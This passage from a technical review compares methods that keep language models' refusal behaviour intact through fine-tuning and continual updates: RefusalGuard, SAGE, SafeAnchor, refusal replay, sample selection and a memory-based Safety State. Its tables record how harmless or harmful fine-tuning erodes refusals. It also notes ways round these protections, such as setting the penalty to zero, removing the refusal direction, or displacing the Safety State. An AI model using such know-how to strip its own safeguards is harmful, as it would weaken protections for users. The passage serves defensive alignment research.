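where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an edit has length 5, with a part of length 3 along the refusal directions and a part of length 4 elsewhere. It costs 9λ, and would still cost 9λ if the second part grew to 40. The stream in this model has 4,096 dimensions, so the module can learn freely in 4,092 of them.

*Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* makes the rule strict. Its method, SAGE, also edits the stream of a frozen model, but requires PΔ(h) = 0, so the edit has no component along the refusal directions. After training on small sets of harmless exam and reading questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers on three test sets with SAGE than with ordinary fine-tuning or unconstrained edits, and its accuracy on the questions stayed competitive.

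RefusalGuard's evaluation also included harmful data. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful answers measured on AdvBench.

| Training data | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% | – | – |
| Grade-school mathematics | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical exam questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
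| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

On harmless data, the constraint lowered accuracy by about two points. The loss looks larger after training on the ten harmful examples, when the RefusalGuard model scored 67.0% on the mathematics test and the LoRA model scored 76.0%. A model can't learn mathematics from ten harmful examples, and the paper doesn't give the original model's score, so it's unclear how much of this gap is damage.

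LoRA and RefusalGuard use different kinds of module, so the table alone doesn't show that the penalty caused the difference. A second experiment on the same model kept the module fixed and varied λ. The original model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests in this test.

| λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 41% | 27% | 17% | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Task score | 78.1 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 76.4 | 74.9 |

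The penalty clearly reduces harmful answers, and most of the reduction comes with little loss in task score. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered the rate of harmful answers by 29 points and the task score by 0.9 points.

Without the penalty, the refusal directions shifted most at layer 16 of the model's 32, among five layers measured between 8 and 24. Other methods located refusal in the same part of this model. Even a developer who trains inside this band could therefore use its location to decide where the penalty is most needed. The same penalty could also be applied to a memory layer, since that layer's output is also a vector added to the residual stream, though neither paper tried this.

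Ten harmful examples are a light attack. In the same model, freezing every layer up to the recovery depth withstood five examples but failed at 100, and nobody has published RefusalGuard's results at 100. The constraint also applies only to the refusal directions of the layer being edited. An edit at layer 8 that avoids those directions still changes the input to layer 9 and every layer above, and could cause those layers to produce a weaker refusal signal. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw something similar when they penalised chosen features at one layer and misalignment returned through others. Anyone who controls the training run can set λ to zero, so the method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers better than one that releases the weights.

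### Whether safety has directions of its own

Protecting some directions and training in the rest assumes that refusal and new skills use different directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tested this assumption by comparing the main directions in which different kinds of training change a model's weight matrices. Updates from harmful training overlapped strongly with updates from helpful training. The paper concludes that these directions form a general learning subspace, which training uses whatever the task, and finds no evidence of a separate subspace for safety.

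If that is right, any projection of the weights must either block the shared directions, which also blocks ordinary learning, or leave them open to harmful training.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA, which projects an adapter's weights in this way, to models that had learned three tasks in sequence. In Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The original model's rates were 5.8% and 72.4%, so the projection moved both partway back. Undoing part of the training would have the same effect, and the experiment didn't measure how well the models still performed the three tasks. In Mistral-7B, the same setting raised harmful answers slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%, although a stricter setting worked better in one task order.

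The objection has less force against RefusalGuard, which protects a few directions in the stream instead of a large part of the weights. Still, its own measurements show some overlap between the training gradient and the refusal directions. For harmful prompts, RefusalGuard reports the length of the gradient's component along those directions, divided by the length of the whole gradient with respect to the stream. This ratio rose from 0.12 to 0.46 during standard fine-tuning. With four protected directions out of 4,096, a random gradient would give about √(4/4096), or 0.03.

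So training changes the model along the refusal directions much more than chance would predict. But the model could evidently learn its task without them, since with λ at 0.1, the ratio ended at 0.20 and the task score fell by less than a point. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* mainly addresses what training happens to change, rather than what the task requires. The drawback is that a model that can learn mathematics without these directions may also be able to learn to comply with harmful requests without them.

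### Why a series of updates is harder

A model that keeps learning needs protection that still works after many updates. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn, with 5,000 harmless examples for each. They scored safety as the average of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary adapters and to 85.2 with their method, which reduced performance on the three subjects by 1.3 points.

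SafeAnchor combines a limit on direction with a check after each update. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safety. If the columns of V are these directions, it replaces each gradient g with

g − VVᵀg

This removes the part of the update that would disturb them. The method relaxes the rule in layers that matter less for safety, which makes it a graded form of placement. After each update it also measures the refusal rate, and if that has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples. This happened after three of 15 updates.

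With SafeAnchor, the model kept 93% of its original score over three updates, compared with 48% with ordinary adapters. If it lost the same share every three updates, it would keep 0.932¹⁰ of its score after 30, or about 49%. Real losses may level off, and the refusal check is meant to make sure they do. It can do so because it always compares the model with the original. SafeAnchor also penalises changes in the model's answers, but it measures them against the model just before the current update, so a slow drift could incur little penalty each time.

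Freezing has a similar weakness. Each update to the layers above the frozen ones starts from the weights the previous update produced, so small amounts of damage could add up.

A developer also can't predict the total effect of several updates by testing each one on its own. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama's rate of harmful answers was only 10.4% after training on science questions first, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of the two orders that put science questions last. The rate can also rise when the tasks are all of the same kind. Three successive batches of code raised it by 22.9 points, with a third as much data in total.

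### Replaying refusals

SafeAnchor retrains on safety examples only when something has gone wrong. Replay mixes them into every update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that look suspicious, with helpful answers. The examples can teach a model in two ways, and the experiment separated them:

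task loss + β × loss on the written replies + α × distance from the original model's scores

The β term trains the model to give the supplied replies. The α term trains it to give each possible next token the same score as the original model did. The next table shows final results averaged over three task orders. "Harmless refused" refers to refusals of the harmless requests that look suspicious.

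| Replay | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, harmless refused | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| None | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original scores preserves the original model, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Training on written replies made both models much safer than the originals, but Mistral now refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Performance on the three tasks was about the same in every case, so a developer who checked only that would not notice these refusals. Making half of the replayed examples harmless reduced Mistral's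 unwanted refusals by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, but raised harmful answers by one to six points.

These models also provide evidence against judging safety by the refusal direction. In Mistral, matching the original scores kept the direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.98), yet the model gave harmful answers to 46.7% of requests. Training on written replies rotated the direction considerably (0.72), and the rate of harmful answers was 1.0%. In Llama, the researchers recomputed the refusal direction after training and removed it. This eliminated 71% of refusals in the model that had matched the original scores but only 6% in the one trained on written replies. The second model must have been refusing by some means that the direction at the measured layer doesn't capture, perhaps another direction or another layer.

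All the task data were harmless, so the experiment can't show whether 350 refusals would outweigh harmful answers in the same training set. Replay should still combine well with choosing which layers to train. When Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers and trained on harmful data, the layers above learned to override refusal, and nothing in the data counteracted this. Replayed refusals would train those layers to keep using what the frozen layers supply.

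### Selecting the training examples

Replay requires a set of safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, instead leave out the task examples that do the most damage. They measure how hard an example pulls on the model by the length of its gradient. For each batch, the method

1. computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%;
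2. computes the gradient for each remaining example;
3. trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median.

Adapters were trained on four harmless datasets in sequence, covering general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. The table shows the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, averaged over the training stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
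|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selected fifth | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The random fifth controls for the amount of training, which accounts for almost half of the improvement in Llama. O-LoRA, which gives each new task its own directions in the adapter, came close to the selection method although it doesn't take safety into account. Selection didn't noticeably reduce average task performance in any model, and raised it by four points in Qwen3, which forgot less of its earlier tasks. However, it increased computation by 51%. Choosing the examples with the shortest gradients was even safer but lowered task performance by one to two points.

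The examples with large gradients were ordinary. Many required a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one. This may help explain why science questions did so much damage at the end of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, although those experiments didn't measure gradients.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether long gradients point back towards the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to refuse. They found a modest effect in the final layer and none in the middle layers. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that the last layers contribute most to refusal words, and it counts against protecting only a middle band of layers.

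Selection doesn't measure whether an example is harmful, and Bach and colleagues didn't test it on harmful data. A few harmful examples in a harmless batch might stand out, because a model that refuses assigns harmful answers very low probability. But the method always keeps the fifth of the batch nearest the median, so if most of the batch is harmful, it will train on harmful examples. Selection might therefore extend the range in which freezing works, by removing some harmful examples when there are few, without helping when there are many.

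### Teaching the model to refuse differently

All these methods try to protect refusals that the model has already learned. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that models forget refusals so easily because they have learned to map every harmful request to one stock sentence, which has little to do with the rest of what they know. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For harmless instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies.

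They tested this by training a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. It learned both within about 100 steps. Before any training, the gradient on the same harmful prompts had a length of 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, but only 7.3 for replies written for each request. By this measure, learning a fixed refusal is similar to memorising an arbitrary string.

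Their alternative is to train on explanations of why each request is harmful. They trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless examples. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | A chat model's usual replies | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
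| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Explanations gave the lowest rate at both points in every model. The evidence that models forget them more slowly is weaker. In Llama, the rate rose by 25.5 points with explanations and 38.0 with fixed refusals. In Qwen, it rose by 29.9 points with explanations, more than with either alternative, and in Mistral it rose slightly less with the chat model's usual replies than with explanations. Much of the final advantage of explanations in Qwen and Mistral came from a lower starting rate.

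Every model answered most harmful requests after purely harmless training. A lower starting rate didn't prevent this. With Zhang and colleagues' method, using preference optimization instead of written replies, Mistral answered 0.2% of harmful requests before the harmless training and 71.3% after it, compared with 75.4% for the standard version. A developer would need further protection during later updates, and placement is one candidate.

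Combining the two would take some care. Researchers located the existing bands in models that refuse with stock phrases, often by counting those phrases. A model that explains the harm instead might rely on different layers, and counting phrases could misclassify its safe answers as failures. Lee and colleagues' frozen models already produced many answers of this kind.

### Storing safety in the model's memory

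*Safin-1* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reverses the idea of placement. It keeps the general model fixed and puts extra safety training in a small module of its own. The models build on Qwen3.5, in which many layers summarise the text so far in a matrix S that they update with every token. Safin-1 saves a copy of this matrix every 512 tokens in 16 of these layers, so that later tokens can consult earlier versions. For a token with query vector q, such a layer computes

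Sq + π₁A₁q + π₂A₂q + …

where the A's are saved matrices and the π's are weights that depend on how relevant each one is to the token. A token can also put weight on an empty entry and so ignore the memory.

The Safety State is an extra matrix in each layer's collection. Training sets its contents, and it is available from the first token of every text. The researchers froze everything else and trained it on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies and 915 harmless requests with helpful ones. They presented each request with three different amounts of earlier conversation. As a control, they trained a rank-8 adapter on the same data for the same number of steps.

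| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless refused | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 6.7% | 8.6% | 71.6 |
| 4B, Safety State | 3.8% | 9.0% | 69.9 |
| 4B, adapter | 5.3% | 13.6% | 69.1 |
| 35B, original | 5.9% | 17.6% | 82.1 |
| 35B, Safety State | 2.8% | 19.6% | 78.6 |
| 35B, adapter | 3.0% | 27.6% | 79.4 |

The Safety State provided at least as much safety as the adapter and caused far fewer unwanted refusals. But it lowered the larger model's scores by about six points on a mathematics competition and four on a coding test.

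This shows that a memory can hold trained safety behaviour. The researchers did no further training, harmless or harmful, after adding the Safety State, so the result doesn't show whether the behaviour would survive further training, including training the same memory on other things. *Safin-1* acknowledges that someone could remove, replace or suppress the Safety State, and leaves open whether several trained states can work together.

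Adding new knowledge in the same form could stop the model from reading the Safety State. By default, each token reads only the four highest-scoring matrices. If the Safety State competes for those places, as the design implies, a newly trained matrix that scores well on harmful requests could push it out. Freezing the Safety State would keep its contents intact but would not prevent this, for the same reason that freezing a band of layers does not guarantee refusal.

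### What placement could add

Choosing where to place the module still has two advantages over these methods. It needs no safety examples or extra computation during training. It also guarantees that the layers below the module process a given prompt exactly as before, so a detector that reads those layers keeps working through any number of updates. RefusalGuard preserves only the part of the residual stream along its chosen directions, and replay preserves only the behavior its examples cover.

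An obvious next experiment would train Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which the limits of freezing are best known, with the lower layers frozen or trainable and with or without replayed refusals. Running each combination on 5, 15 and 100 harmful examples, with a matched freeze for comparison, would show whether placement still helps when replay is used. Repeating the 5-example runs over 20 updates would test the case that matters most for a model that keeps learning.
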